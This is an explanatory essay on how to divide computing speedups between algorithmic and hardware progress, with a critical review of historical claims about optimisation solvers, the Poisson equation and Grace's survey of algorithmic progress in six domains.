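# Separating algorithmic from hardware progress in long computations, and measuring speedups against an extrapolated baseline

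## How a speedup is divided between algorithm and hardware

A computation that took a year in one decade may take a minute in the next. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because newer processors run at higher clock speeds, do more in each clock cycle and access memory faster. The rest comes from better algorithms, which need fewer steps. Separating the two is useful in several fields. Cryptographers have to estimate how long a secret key will stay safe, and either a better algorithm or a faster chip could break it. Firms that plan with large optimisation programs must decide whether to spend on machines or on software. Forecasters of artificial intelligence want to know how much progress would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing.

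Nobody can time an algorithm on its own. Johnson notes in *Comparability*, a set of slides on experiments with algorithms, that an experimenter really tests code that supposedly implements the algorithm, together with a particular compiler (the software that translates code into machine instructions) and a particular machine. A single measured time combines the effects of all three, and separating them takes either more runs or more assumptions.

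### Why the factors multiply

The *hardware factor* is how many times faster the same program runs on the newer machine. The *algorithmic factor* is how many times faster the newer program solves the same problem on the same machine. Write T(program, machine) for a running time, and the total speedup becomes

$$\frac{T(\text{old},\text{old})}{T(\text{new},\text{new})}=\frac{T(\text{old},\text{old})}{T(\text{old},\text{new})}\times\frac{T(\text{old},\text{new})}{T(\text{new},\text{new})}$$

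The total speedup is a hardware factor times an algorithmic factor. The hardware factor is the old program's time on the old machine divided by its time on the new machine. The algorithmic factor is the old program's time on the new machine divided by the new program's time on that machine. The old program's time on the new machine cancels, so the identity holds whatever the numbers are. The faster machine cuts the running time to a fraction, and the better program then cuts the remaining time to a fraction. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, put the hardware factor at about 20 and the algorithmic factor at about 9 for linear programming, which means finding the best plan when the costs and limits are all weighted sums. Together these give a total speedup of about 180.

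Hours saved are a poor way to divide a speedup between algorithm and hardware, because each one's share depends on which change comes first. Suppose a faster machine and a better program together cut a job from 180 hours to 1. If the machine comes first, it saves 171 hours and the program saves only 8 more. If the program comes first, it saves 160 hours and the machine saves 19. The first change gets most of the credit because it has more hours to cut.

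Logarithms remove the dependence on order because they turn products into sums: log 180 = log 20 + log 9. Hardware's share of the speedup is then log 20 / log 180, or 58%, and the algorithm's share is 42%, in any base of logarithm. The shares still depend on the order if the factors themselves change with it, as they often do.

### One crossed experiment in full

Suppose a research group still has a working old computer next to its new one, and has both an old program and its successor. The group runs each program on each machine, on the same problem. This is a *crossed experiment*, and with invented numbers it might come out like this:

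| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 hours | 50 hours |
| New program | 100 hours | 2 hours |

The total speedup is 1,000 / 2 = 500. If the group replaces the machine first, the old program drops from 1,000 hours to 50, a hardware factor of 20, and the new program then cuts the time from 50 hours to 2, an algorithmic factor of 25. If it replaces the program first, the algorithmic factor is 10 (1,000 hours to 100) and the hardware factor is 50 (100 hours to 2). On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm gets 52% of the credit when the machine is replaced first and 37% when the program is replaced first. Both calculations are correct, so the group could report either share.

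The split depends on the order because the new program gives a larger speedup on the new machine than on the old one. The *interaction* is the ratio of these two algorithmic factors, here 25 / 10 = 2.5. The ratio of the hardware factors is the same, 50 / 20, so the total speedup is 20 × 10 × 2.5 = 500. If the interaction were 1, the split would be the same in either order. The term is also used below for the change in the algorithmic factor between small and large problems.

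Interactions like this can arise because a modern processor has several cores, each able to run its own stream of work. Koch and colleagues note that these bring "almost no automatic benefit for existing codes". An old program leaves most of the new chip idle until somebody redesigns it to use the extra cores. Algorithms can also influence hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, point out that chip designers can build for the demands of current algorithms, and they concede that the two kinds of progress "cannot be separated entirely". An interaction can also fall below 1. If a new program gains its speed mainly by avoiding slow memory, it gains less on a machine whose memory is fast.

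Sometimes one cell of the table can't be filled, because the new program needs more memory than the old machine has, or instructions that it lacks. Koch and colleagues found that current parallel solvers would not run on 32-bit computers from around 2001, so they got their factors of 20 for hardware and 9 for algorithms by changing the machine first and then the program. The hardware factor of 20 is an average. When they ran one unchanged solver on 33 linear programs, on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern processor, the factor ranged from 16 to nearly 47 depending on the problem.

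### Averaging over the orders

If two orders give two answers, the obvious repair is to average them. On logarithms, the average of two factors is their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

$$\text{hardware}=\sqrt{20\times 50}\approx 31.6 \qquad \text{algorithm}=\sqrt{25\times 10}\approx 15.8$$

The product is 500 again, and the shares are 56% and 44%. This is the *Shapley* split, after a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a group whose members are worth more together than apart. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, built a general method for economists on it. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, give four properties that single it out from every other rule:

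- The contributions add up to the total.
- The order of the inputs makes no difference.
- An input that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- The contributions are linear in the quantity under division, so that doubling that quantity doubles each of them.

For two inputs, the rule gives each input its own effect plus half of the interaction. In the example, hardware gets 20 × √2.5 and the algorithm gets 10 × √2.5.

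With three inputs, the Shapley rule averages over six orders. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used it to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, computing power and data. The shares can also depend on the scale. In the invented experiment, hardware gets 56% when the rule is applied to logarithms, but would get 52.5% of the 998 hours saved if it were applied to hours. Anyone using the method ought to repeat the split on a second scale, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, getting nearly the same shares.

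Averaging hides the interaction between algorithm and hardware. A table with times of 1,000, 31.6, 63.2 and 2 hours would have no interaction, yet it would produce the same pair, 31.6 and 15.8, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the pair alone. The difference matters in practice. In the original example, the new program gives a speedup of 10 on the old machine and 25 on the new one, neither of which is the averaged 15.8. Averaging also gives both orders of upgrade equal weight, although a real laboratory will have bought either its machine or its program first. The Shapley split shares credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to what to buy next, for which the four original times are better.

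Many studies never obtain all four running times. They estimate the total gain and the part due to hardware, then attribute the rest to the algorithm. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Katja Grace did this for chess and Go. She estimated how much playing strength improves when hardware doubles, and credited software with the improvement that faster machines did not explain. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) does the same for office work done with language models. It attributes about 56% of the reduction in working time to the computation used to train the models, and 44% to a remainder that includes model design, software optimisation and the users' own learning. The paper likens this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured inputs do not explain.

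In the invented experiment, a residual calculation would divide the total speedup of 500 by the old program's hardware factor of 20 and attribute the remaining factor of 25 to the algorithm. That 25 also includes the entire interaction between algorithm and hardware, plus any error in the other two numbers, so it doesn't measure the algorithm's contribution alone. A residual is still worth having when nothing better is available.

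### What stays fixed

An experimenter measuring a speedup chooses what the two runs have in common, usually the problem they solve. Suppose the old program needs n³ steps for a problem of size n, and the new program needs 100n². At size 100, both need the same number of steps. At size 1,000, the old program needs a billion steps and the new one a hundred million, so the algorithmic factor is 10. At size 10,000, the factor is 100. A gain that grows with the size of the problem or the amount of computation is called a *scale-dependent gain*, so a single number can't describe it.

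The comparison can also hold the time fixed. In the billion steps that the old program spends on size 1,000, the new program can handle a problem of size 3,160 or so. The old program would need about 32 billion steps for that larger problem. The new algorithm is therefore 10 times better when the two programs are compared at the old size, and about 32 times better when they are compared at the new size. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* draws this distinction for AI training, and warns that discussions often conflate the two measures even though their values may differ.

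Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, argued that fixing the problem size was mostly an academic habit, since "in practice, the problem size scales with the number of processors". People who get a faster weather computer usually refine the grid rather than run the same forecast in less time. This is a reason to compare programs at the larger size, where scale-dependent gains look best, but it means measuring the old program on a problem nobody would have used it for.

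Time limits cause a related difficulty. Fichte and colleagues gave each solver 900 seconds per problem and counted how many problems it solved. This is a clean comparison, but it doesn't give a speedup factor, because a solver that solves 20% more problems is not necessarily 1.2 times faster. To get a factor, experimenters commonly record the time limit as the time of a failed run, which makes the speedup depend on the limit. If the new program finishes in one minute and the old one never finishes, the speedup is 60 with a one-hour limit and 1,440 with a one-day limit. Koch and colleagues say that one can reach any speedup by adding problems that the old codes cannot solve and raising the time limit.

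Measuring cost instead of time changes the division again. If the new machine in the invented experiment costs four times as much per hour, the hardware factor falls from 20 in time to 5 in cost. The algorithmic factor measured on that machine stays at 25, assuming both programs cost the same to license, so the algorithm's share rises from about half to two thirds.

A speedup can also come from accepting a less accurate answer. A program that finds a delivery route within 1% of the shortest can be far quicker than one that proves its route is the shortest, and *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) counts approximate solutions among the ways to raise effective computing power. That is reasonable if the user can accept the 1% error, but part of the speedup then comes from giving up accuracy, and the comparison should state how much. Where quality is a matter of degree,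 the measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly better algorithms halve the computation needed to train an image classifier. From the same fitted data, they got a halving time of 7.7 months for a model that labels 60% of test images correctly and 0.67 months for one that labels 88% correctly, which is more than ten times faster. Early models could reach 60% with a little more computation, but hardly any amount would have brought them to 88%.

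### New methods, better code, better settings, more machines

The algorithmic factor defined above covers everything that changed between the old program and the new one, and at least three different things can change.

A new algorithm in the strict sense changes the steps. Replacing bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items, with quicksort, which splits a list and sorts the parts, reduces the work for long lists on any machine. A better implementation keeps the method but runs it more efficiently, through tighter code, a better compiler or faster library routines. Comparisons of algorithms can easily include these implementation gains. If somebody rewrites a 2012 method with today's libraries, the rewrite runs faster than the original, so the measured algorithmic factor is smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations of older models from their data partly for this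 reason. Either version is a valid baseline, but a factor measured against the original program includes implementation gains, while one measured against a modern rewrite comes closer to isolating the effect of the method.

An unchanged program can run faster with better settings for parameters such as the size of the search region to cover before moving on. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, credited careful parameter selection with a good part of the savings in their record computations. Koch and colleagues ran commercial solvers with default settings throughout, and acknowledged that hand-tuning might have helped the old programs more than the new ones. Unless somebody measures the gains from implementation and parameters separately, both are counted in the algorithmic factor.

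Parts of a program can also interact, so the gains from separate improvements often don't multiply to give the combined gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several improvements to language-model training one at a time. The product of the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold saving. In integer programming (linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers), the combined gain can exceed the product, because one simplification of a problem makes the next possible.

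A speedup bought with a larger budget counts as neither algorithmic nor hardware progress. Renting 1,000 cores instead of one brings the answer sooner, but the amount of computing stays the same or goes up. The speedup may also be less than 1,000 times, since some steps have to wait for others. In the classical calculation that Gustafson set out to revise, a program with 1% of such sequential work runs only 91 times faster on 1,024 processors. For this reason, researchers who report very large computations prefer to count *core-years*, where one core-year is the work of one processor core for one year. A thousand cores for a year and a hundred cores for ten years both count as 1,000 core-years. Core-years from different records can be compared only after converting for the type of core.

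### When the old program cannot run on the new problem

All of this requires running the old program, which nobody can do for the largest computations. A team that has just factored a record-size number will not use thousands of core-years to repeat the job with ten-year-old software. The old software may also be unavailable, as Arza, Pérez and colleagues observe of optimisation research generally in *On the fair comparison of optimization algorithms in different machines*.

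The substitute is an *extrapolated baseline*, which is the computing time the new computation would have taken if an earlier record had been scaled up and nothing else had improved. It has three inputs. C is the computing time of the earlier record in core-years. R is how many times harder the new problem is, according to a formula or a trend. H is how many times as fast a new core is as an old one.

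$$\text{baseline}=\frac{C\times R}{H} \qquad\qquad \text{algorithmic factor}\approx\frac{\text{baseline}}{\text{observed cost}}$$

Suppose the earlier record took 600 core-years, the new problem is 4 times harder, and the new cores are 1.5 times faster. The baseline is then 600 × 4 / 1.5 = 1,600 core-years. If the new computation took 400 core-years, the algorithmic factor is 4, which includes gains from better code and parameters.

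The formula credits the algorithm with whatever speedup the other inputs don't explain, so an error in any input distorts the algorithm's share. The scaling rule is usually the least reliable input. For the number field sieve, the fastest known classical algorithm for factoring large general integers, theory gives a growth formula with an unspecified correction in the exponent, and Boudot and colleagues warn that this correction can easily hide moderate speedups. A rule that correctly describes growth for enormous numbers can still be far off between two particular sizes. If the rule gives an R of 6 instead of 4, the algorithm's factor rises from 4 to 6.

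Clock speeds alone are not enough to convert running times between machines, because memory often limits a program's speed. A core's speed can also depend on what the chip's other cores are doing. Koch and colleagues saw one stream of work slow to half speed when they kept the other seven cores busy. It is best to avoid conversion by running the new program on the same hardware as the old one. Boudot and colleagues happened to have access to processors identical to those used for an earlier record, and ran the main stage of their own program on them.

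The result also depends on which earlier record is used. The formula treats C as the computing time needed to do the job well with the methods of its day, but the record may have taken longer than necessary because its team was in a hurry or had free machines and little reason to economise. If a more careful group could have done the 600 core-year job in 450, the baseline falls to 1,200 and the algorithmic factor to 3, although the new computation hasn't changed. Age matters as well, because with an older record the scaling rule and the hardware conversion must both cover a larger gap. Boudot and colleagues decided that a comparison with a 2009 factoring record "would have very limited meaning". They instead used a 2016 record for a related problem, the discrete logarithm, which is to find the exponent x given g, p and the remainder when g^x is divided by p.

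These errors multiply, as the factors do. If R could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and H by a factor of 1.25, the result of 4 could be anything from about 2.1 to 7.5, even without counting any doubt about the earlier record. An extrapolated baseline can therefore establish a tenfold improvement fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence for a 30% improvement.

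## Early claims that algorithms had matched hardware, to 2013

Between 2002 and 2013, researchers and government advisers repeatedly argued that better algorithms had sped up computing at least as much as better machines had. They stated the total speedups with more confidence than their evidence justified. That evidence consisted of operation counts, timings of one company's software, and data that other people had collected for other reasons, and the same few examples recurred.

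### The Poisson equation on a grid

The Poisson equation gives the electric potential that a distribution of charge produces, and similar equations appear in simulations of fluids, plasmas and gravity. To solve it on a computer, a programmer divides a cube into n × n × n cells and writes one linear equation per cell, linking the value there to the values in the six neighbouring cells. The computer then solves these n³ equations for n³ unknowns.

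The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003) includes a table showing how the work for this task shrank over four decades. Keyes (2008), the report's editor-in-chief, presented it in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing* with the entries below. The last column gives the values of the formulas for n = 64, with logarithms to base 2 and every constant set to 1.

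| Year | Method | Numbers to store | Operations | Operations at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded Gaussian elimination | n⁵ | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| 1950 | Successive over-relaxation | n³ | n⁴ log n | 101 million |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n³ | n^3.5 log n | 12.6 million |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | n³ | 262,144 |

Gaussian elimination removes the unknowns one at a time by subtracting multiples of one equation from others. If the programmer numbers the cells layer by layer, a cell's most distant neighbour is n² places away in the list, so each elimination changes about n² entries in each of about n² equations. That makes n⁴ operations for each of n³ unknowns, or n⁷ in total.

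The later methods start from a guess and improve it. Successive over-relaxation sweeps through the grid, correcting each cell from its neighbours and deliberately overshooting a little. Each sweep takes about n³ operations, and the method needs about n log n sweeps. The conjugate gradient method computes each correction so that it doesn't undo the earlier ones. Its exponent of 3.5 assumes a preconditioner, which is a quick approximate solver that guides each step. Without one, the number of steps grows about as fast as the number of sweeps in over-relaxation.

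Multigrid uses the fact that sweeps remove jagged errors quickly but smooth ones slowly. After a few sweeps, the program copies the remaining error to a coarser grid, where a smooth error looks jagged, and repeats the process until the grid is tiny. Each coarser grid has an eighth as many cells, so the extra grids add little work. The total work is proportional to n³, which is the slowest growth possible because writing down the answer alone takes n³ steps.

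From the first row to the last, the work falls by a factor of n⁷ / n³ = n⁴. For n = 64 that is 16,777,216, or 24 doublings, enough to cut six months to about a second. Keyes assumed that processors double in speed every 18 months, which also gives 24 doublings over the roughly 36 years between the two methods. Algorithms and hardware therefore appear to have contributed exactly the same factor.

Algorithms and hardware tie because n was set to 64. The algorithmic factor is about a million at n = 32 and 268 million at n = 128, while the assumed hardware factor stays the same. Because the algorithmic gain is scale-dependent, choosing a different grid size could make algorithms win or lose by any margin. The Department of Energy's caption acknowledges that algorithms matter more for larger problems.

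The starting date matters even more. Of the 24 doublings in the table, about 15 came between 1947 and 1950, when over-relaxation replaced elimination. Conjugate gradients added 3 over the next 21 years, and multigrid added between 5 and 6. Starting the comparison in 1950 gives an improvement by 1984 of a few hundred times from algorithms and nearly 7 million times from hardware, at the same assumed rate. So the example doesn't show that algorithms and hardware improved at similar rates throughout the period, even though their total gains match.

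Nobody measured either factor on a machine. At n = 64, banded elimination has to store 64⁵ numbers, over a billion, which is far more than any computer of 1947 could hold. The baseline for the old method is therefore extrapolated to a job that no one could have attempted. The hardware rate is also an assumption, and probably too high for this problem. The U.S. Department of Energy noted elsewhere in the report that memory had improved much more slowly than processors, and methods that sweep through a large grid spend much of their time waiting for memory.

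The table also leaves out the constants. Ruede (2025), in *Solvers for Extreme Scale Computing*, insists on including them, because once the operation count grows almost in proportion to the number of unknowns, "the constant is the critical quantity". If multigrid needed 50 operations per cell and elimination needed exactly n⁷, the gain at n = 64 would drop from 16.8 million to about 336,000, or from 24 doublings to about 18. The gain would still be huge because the operation counts differ by a factor of order n⁴, but when two modern methods both grow like n³, the constants determine which is faster.

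Timings from working programs showed much smaller gains. Keyes described two American codes for simulating fusion plasmas, both of which spent over 90% of their running time on linear systems. Switching to multigrid made one of them about 5 times faster. In the other, the team replaced conjugate gradients with a modern form of direct elimination, which made two-dimensional tests 100 times faster and three-dimensional production runs about 5 times faster. This reverses the order of the table, where elimination comes before conjugate gradients. The team made the change because the code's equations were less well-behaved than Poisson's and they wanted a solver that would not fail on them. One should also expect gains of about 5 times when the old program is a reasonable one from a few years earlier instead of a method from 1947.

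### Bixby's timings of linear programming solvers

The evidence from linear programming is better because it comes from actual runs of the programs. Robert Bixby founded the company behind the CPLEX solver in 1988 and could still run its old versions years later. In *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, Bixby (2002) reviewed the field's progress since the late 1980s and concluded, in a passage Koch and colleagues quote, that machines and algorithms had each contributed "three orders of magnitude", a combined million-fold speedup. A model that might have taken a year to solve a decade earlier by then took about half a minute.

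Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, updates the same comparison to 2004. He puts the algorithmic speedup over those sixteen years at a factor of 3,300 and the hardware speedup at 1,600, for a total of 5.28 million. (The printed calculation has 2,000 for the machines, evidently a slip, since only 1,600 gives the printed total.) On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 52% of the total speedup. The solver doubled in speed about every 16 months and the machines about every 18.

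The figure of 3,300 compares the primal simplex method in 1988 with the fastest of three methods in 2004, as Bixby (2022) explains in *Linear Programming*. Primal simplex moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted plans, improving the plan at each step. By 2004 CPLEX also had the dual simplex method, which approaches the best plan from outside the permitted region, and a barrier method, which cuts through the interior. Bixby ran each model with all three and counted only the fastest time. In the 2012 history he conceded that "one can argue whether this is a legitimate approach".

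The choice is defensible, since a user who can't tell which method will be fastest can run all three side by side. That takes at most three times as much computing as the fastest method alone, so the gain would still be at least a factor of 1,100. But the comparison with hardware is close enough for the choice to matter, because a factor of 1,100 would be smaller than the gain from hardware.

One airline model shows how much the choice of method could matter with the hardware held fixed. It assigned aircraft to routes and had 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, which is small by later standards. In 1987 the first CPLEX worked on it for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding even a permitted plan. In the 1990s Bixby's team timed four methods on a single workstation, using the same version of CPLEX:

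| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, standard rule for choosing steps | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge rule | 273 |

The best method was 100 times faster than the worst. The steepest-edge rule, which picks the step that most improves the plan per unit of distance, made the dual method 9 times faster. The team had tried the dual method because the primal method had failed on this model, and its success led to the algorithm that became the solver's standard.

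Commercial comparisons of the time combined gains from hardware and algorithms. In the early to mid 1990s, Bixby's company and the computer maker SGI built a new barrier solver that was about 40 times faster than its main rival, IBM's OSL. Two airlines considering a merger got an answer in 5 minutes instead of 3 or 4 hours. The latest SGI hardware contributed a factor of 3 to 4, running eight processors in parallel 4 to 5, and a better order for eliminating the unknowns another 3 to 4. On a logarithmic scale, only about a third of the speedup came from a new algorithm in the strict sense used in the first section.

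In 2007 Bixby ran a much larger test on integer programming. He ran more than 1,800 models from industry and universities through every CPLEX release since 1991, recompiling each release for the same type of machine to remove the effects of hardware and compiler improvements. For each pair of consecutive releases, he calculated the geometric mean of the ratios of their solution times, using the models that at least one of the two had solved. He then multiplied these means together and got a total speedup factor of over 29,000.

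Bixby had to multiply the speedups between successive releases because each model had a time limit of 30,000 seconds. A direct comparison of the first and last releases would count any model the old release could not finish as taking 30,000 seconds, so the new release would have to solve it in about one second to show a speedup of 29,000. For the average to be that high, nearly every model would have to show such a speedup. Bixby therefore called his figure a "projected" improvement. Multiplying avoids the restriction imposed by the time limit, but the speedup between each pair of releases is averaged over a somewhat different set of models, so 29,000 is not the measured speedup for any fixed set of problems.

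### Where the 43 million comes from

The most widely repeated speedup of the period, larger than any of Bixby's averages, comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a review of federal computing research that the US President's science advisers published in December 2010. Its main example, in a passage headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", is credited to Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. The advisers attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. They added that algorithms had sped up integer programming by a factor of about 30,000 between 1991 and 2008, which closely matches Bixby's CPLEX result.

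From these examples in optimisation, they concluded that algorithms had "vastly exceeded" processors in many areas. The New York Times reported the figures in March 2011, and the Kurzweil Library's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) repeated them in a digest. The digest described the source as "a study of progress" on a benchmark task, which sounds like a survey of many problems.

It was one model. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, lists the runs. The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and every run used a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, an ordinary PC processor of the time:

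| CPLEX version | Year of release | Time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 | 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 9.0 | 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

Bixby started version 1.0 on 13 November 2002, and the run took 29.8 days. Dividing that by 59.1 seconds gives the speedup of 43,500. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the famous 82-year figure is evidently an extrapolation from this run on a modern machine. Nobody timed the job on hardware from 1988, and such a machine probably could not have held the model, since one eight-byte number per variable takes nearly 13 megabytes and a solver needs many numbers per variable.

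Bixby measured only the two cells of the crossed experiment that use the new machine. He therefore measured the algorithmic factor on fixed hardware, but the hardware factor of 1,000 is a round number that someone multiplied in afterwards. If they had used Bixby's own figure of 1,600, the headline would have been 131 years and the total speedup 70 million, though his measurements would have been the same.

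A single model can establish that an improvement of this size happened on a real industrial problem, but not what a typical user gained. The old program could eventually solve the model, so the factor doesn't depend on a time limit. The speedup was about 13 times the average of 3,300 for Bixby's test models over nearly the same years. The gap is wider for the later years. Between 1997 and 2003 the planning model became about 90 times faster to solve. In Bixby's 2002 study, the average speedup over 677 models between 1997 and 2001 was only 2.3, though it exceeded 20 for models with more than half a million constraints. The periods differ by two years, but it is fairly clear that large models, including the planning model, gained most.

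The model may also have been chosen for its dramatic results. A solver company has a library of thousands of models and a strong incentive to show customers the one with the largest speedup. This doesn't make the measurement wrong, but the model is a poor stand-in for linear programming as a whole, let alone for algorithms in general.

### Grace's survey of six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) surveyed several fields rather than relying on single examples. Katja Grace did the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to know how fast software might improve once machines could improve it. She called it "a collection of first glances" and looked for fields where existing records made progress easy to measure. The table has seven rows because she counted games as one field.

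| Field | What Grace used | Rate of progress | Split with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Best times on problems that recurred in the 2007, 2009 and 2011 solver competitions | About 10% less time per year | Hardware nearly constant |
| Chess | Ratings of the top programs over four decades | About 50 rating points per year | Roughly half each, very uncertain |
| Go | Handicap matches and online ratings over three decades | About one handicap stone per year | Roughly half each |
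| Factoring | Size and computing time of record factorisations | About 5.5 more digits per year | Undecided |
| Physics simulation | A published chart for fusion energy | Exponential growth in effective speed | Roughly half each |
| Optimisation | Mainly Bixby's tests of successive solver versions | Integer programming speed doubled yearly | Hardware constant |
| Machine learning | Accuracy on speech, translation and vision tests | Shrinking gains in percentage points | Not separated |

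Overall, she found that gains from algorithms had been "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large" as gains from hardware. These percentages compare rates of improvement, so if machines became 1,000 times faster over some period, algorithms at 100% would have added another factor of 1,000, and algorithms at 50% a factor of about 32.

The two fields with nearly constant hardware give the cleanest numbers, and both fall outside the range of 50% to 100%. If hardware doubles every 18 months, integer programming, at one doubling a year, improved 150% as fast as hardware. Satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, improved about a quarter as fast as hardware, with solvers needing 10% less time each year. Grace's detailed tables show faster improvement in satisfiability than her summary does. On the 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that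 she could follow from one competition to the next, the best time fell by 19% per year, which is nearly half the rate of hardware. The 50% to 100% range is best read as the rough centre of widely scattered results.

The satisfiability data also show a scale effect like the one in linear programming. Performance improved by 9% a year on problems that at first took under a second, and by 24% a year on those that took over 100 seconds. A survey of only hard problems would show much faster progress from the same solvers.

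The hardware estimates were noisy. In chess, they ranged from none to all of the roughly 50 rating points that programs gained each year. Grace needed to know how many points a program gains when its processor doubles in speed. One older rule held that a sixfold speedup lets a program look one move further ahead, which is worth about 200 points, or 77 per doubling. If hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, it would account for about 50 points a year, leaving nothing for software. Grace thought this implausible, since newer programs clearly beat older ones on equal machines. Her other estimate came from the Swedish rating list, which moved to faster computers in 2008. Ratings rose by 120 points on average, but the new machines also had four times as many processor cores and a 64-bit operating system. After subtracting the effects of those changes, she attributed 0 to 30 points to the doubling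 in speed.

The top rating on the same list jumped at the end of 2008, when the organisers switched machines and a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. The list alone could not separate the effects of the two changes. Other lists that had kept the same hardware also showed a jump, so Grace concluded that both changes had contributed.

The method did not work for factoring. Computing times for the record factorizations had grown about ten-thousandfold in two decades, and Grace could not find a reasonable estimate of how long a larger number should take to factor, which is the problem that extrapolated baselines address.

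She warned that the algorithms people write about may be those that have improved fastest, and advised treating many of the estimates "as being optimistic rather than representative". Competition results are more trustworthy than retrospective accounts, because the organisers choose the problems before they know the results. Her chart of fusion simulations came from the second volume of the Department of Energy report, whose authors wanted funding for simulation and probably picked examples that showed progress. She wrote that the production-planning model behind the 43 million figure "was very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

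The six fields provide less independent support than their number suggests. The optimisation figures trace back to Bixby, and the physics chart to the report that contains the Poisson table. The evidence from factoring and machine learning doesn't separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones. Only chess, Go and satisfiability provide new evidence on the split, and the chess estimate hardly constrains it. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the range of 50% to 100% "with low confidence", which seems appropriate. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a much broader count, found that around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all, which suggests that the choice of fields had affected the earlier estimates.

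Grace ended by proposing to obtain historical programs and run them on modern hardware, which would give more reliable data and let researchers separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware. Others later did this for optimisation, satisfiability and chess.

### Why the two rates might look alike

The economist Robin Hanson saw a draft of Grace's survey in 2013 and asked why algorithms and hardware should improve at similar rates. Huge companies make hardware in enormous factories with tight coordination, while algorithms come from many small groups that copy one another and mostly work on their own specialized problems. Processes this different would ordinarily advance at very different speeds, yet algorithmic rates seemed to be well within a factor of two of hardware rates.

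Besides the 43 million figure, Hanson cited two pairs of numbers. Over 25 years, solvers for sparse linear systems (those in which each equation involves few of the unknowns) had gained four orders of magnitude from hardware and six from software. Over 30 years, simulations of many bodies attracting one another had gained seven from hardware and ten from software. In all three cases, the algorithmic gain, measured in orders of magnitude, is close to one and a half times the hardware gain.

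Part of the coincidence between algorithmic and hardware gains may come from how people picked the examples, since they rarely present cases in which algorithms contributed almost nothing. For the Poisson equation, whether the two gains match depends on the grid size. Satisfiability and integer programming differ sixfold in Grace's summary figures. Still, that difference is small compared with the gap between computing and most other technologies, which have not improved a millionfold in forty years, so Hanson's question still applies in a weaker form.

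He considered four common causes. Digital technologies might improve quickly because engineers can reason about them formally, but many digital products have improved more slowly. Better software tools might help both groups, but tools don't feature prominently in accounts of the two fields. New algorithms might make each generation of chips possible, but that was not the account he had heard. He preferred the fourth, that hardware drives algorithms. On this view, there are always decent ideas for better algorithms, but most need too much computing power to explore on the machines of the day. Faster machines let researchers try more of them, and some turn out to beat existing methods.

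Hanson soon added a variant in which people already know the better algorithm but can't use it yet, because it has a large fixed overhead that is worthwhile only on big problems or big machines. As hardware grows, users switch to such algorithms without having to explore further.

The history of optimisation has examples that support both versions and some that count against them. In his account of the IBM 360 computers of around 1970, Bixby said their greater capabilities mattered less for speed than for letting programmers try methods "that would have been unworkable on the previous generation". One earlier machine had only tape storage, so integer programming codes had to search each branch to the bottom before backtracking. Later machines removed that restriction. Grace's survey has an example that supports the second version. In 2012 an image-recognition program made errors on 15% of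 a test set, compared with about 25% for its rivals. The computer scientist Yann LeCun told a colleague of Grace's that the program used "a relatively well established method", and he credited its results to a very efficient implementation on graphics processors.

The largest single jump in Bixby's integer programming test fits Hanson's account poorly. In 1998 one release of CPLEX improved on its predecessor by a factor of more than 10, because the team had systematically added ideas from thirty years of published theory. Researchers using modified commercial programs had already shown in the 1980s that several of these ideas worked on real problems. The machines could run them, but the vendors had not built them in. Bixby blamed the success of the older codes, which had made everybody content with what they had. Over-relaxation also fits the account poorly, because it had brought most of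 the gain in the Poisson table by 1950, before hardware had much time to improve.

Around the time Hanson wrote, single processors had nearly stopped getting faster, while chips kept gaining cores. If his theory is right and hardware drives algorithmic progress, that progress should slow for algorithms that must run their steps in sequence and continue for those that can divide the work. When limits on power use later slow parallel hardware too, algorithmic progress should slow by a similar amount. The theory implies that funding hardware research would bring algorithmic gains as well, while cutting algorithm research would delay them only a little. Hanson also thought the theory made huge gains from self-improving algorithms less likely.

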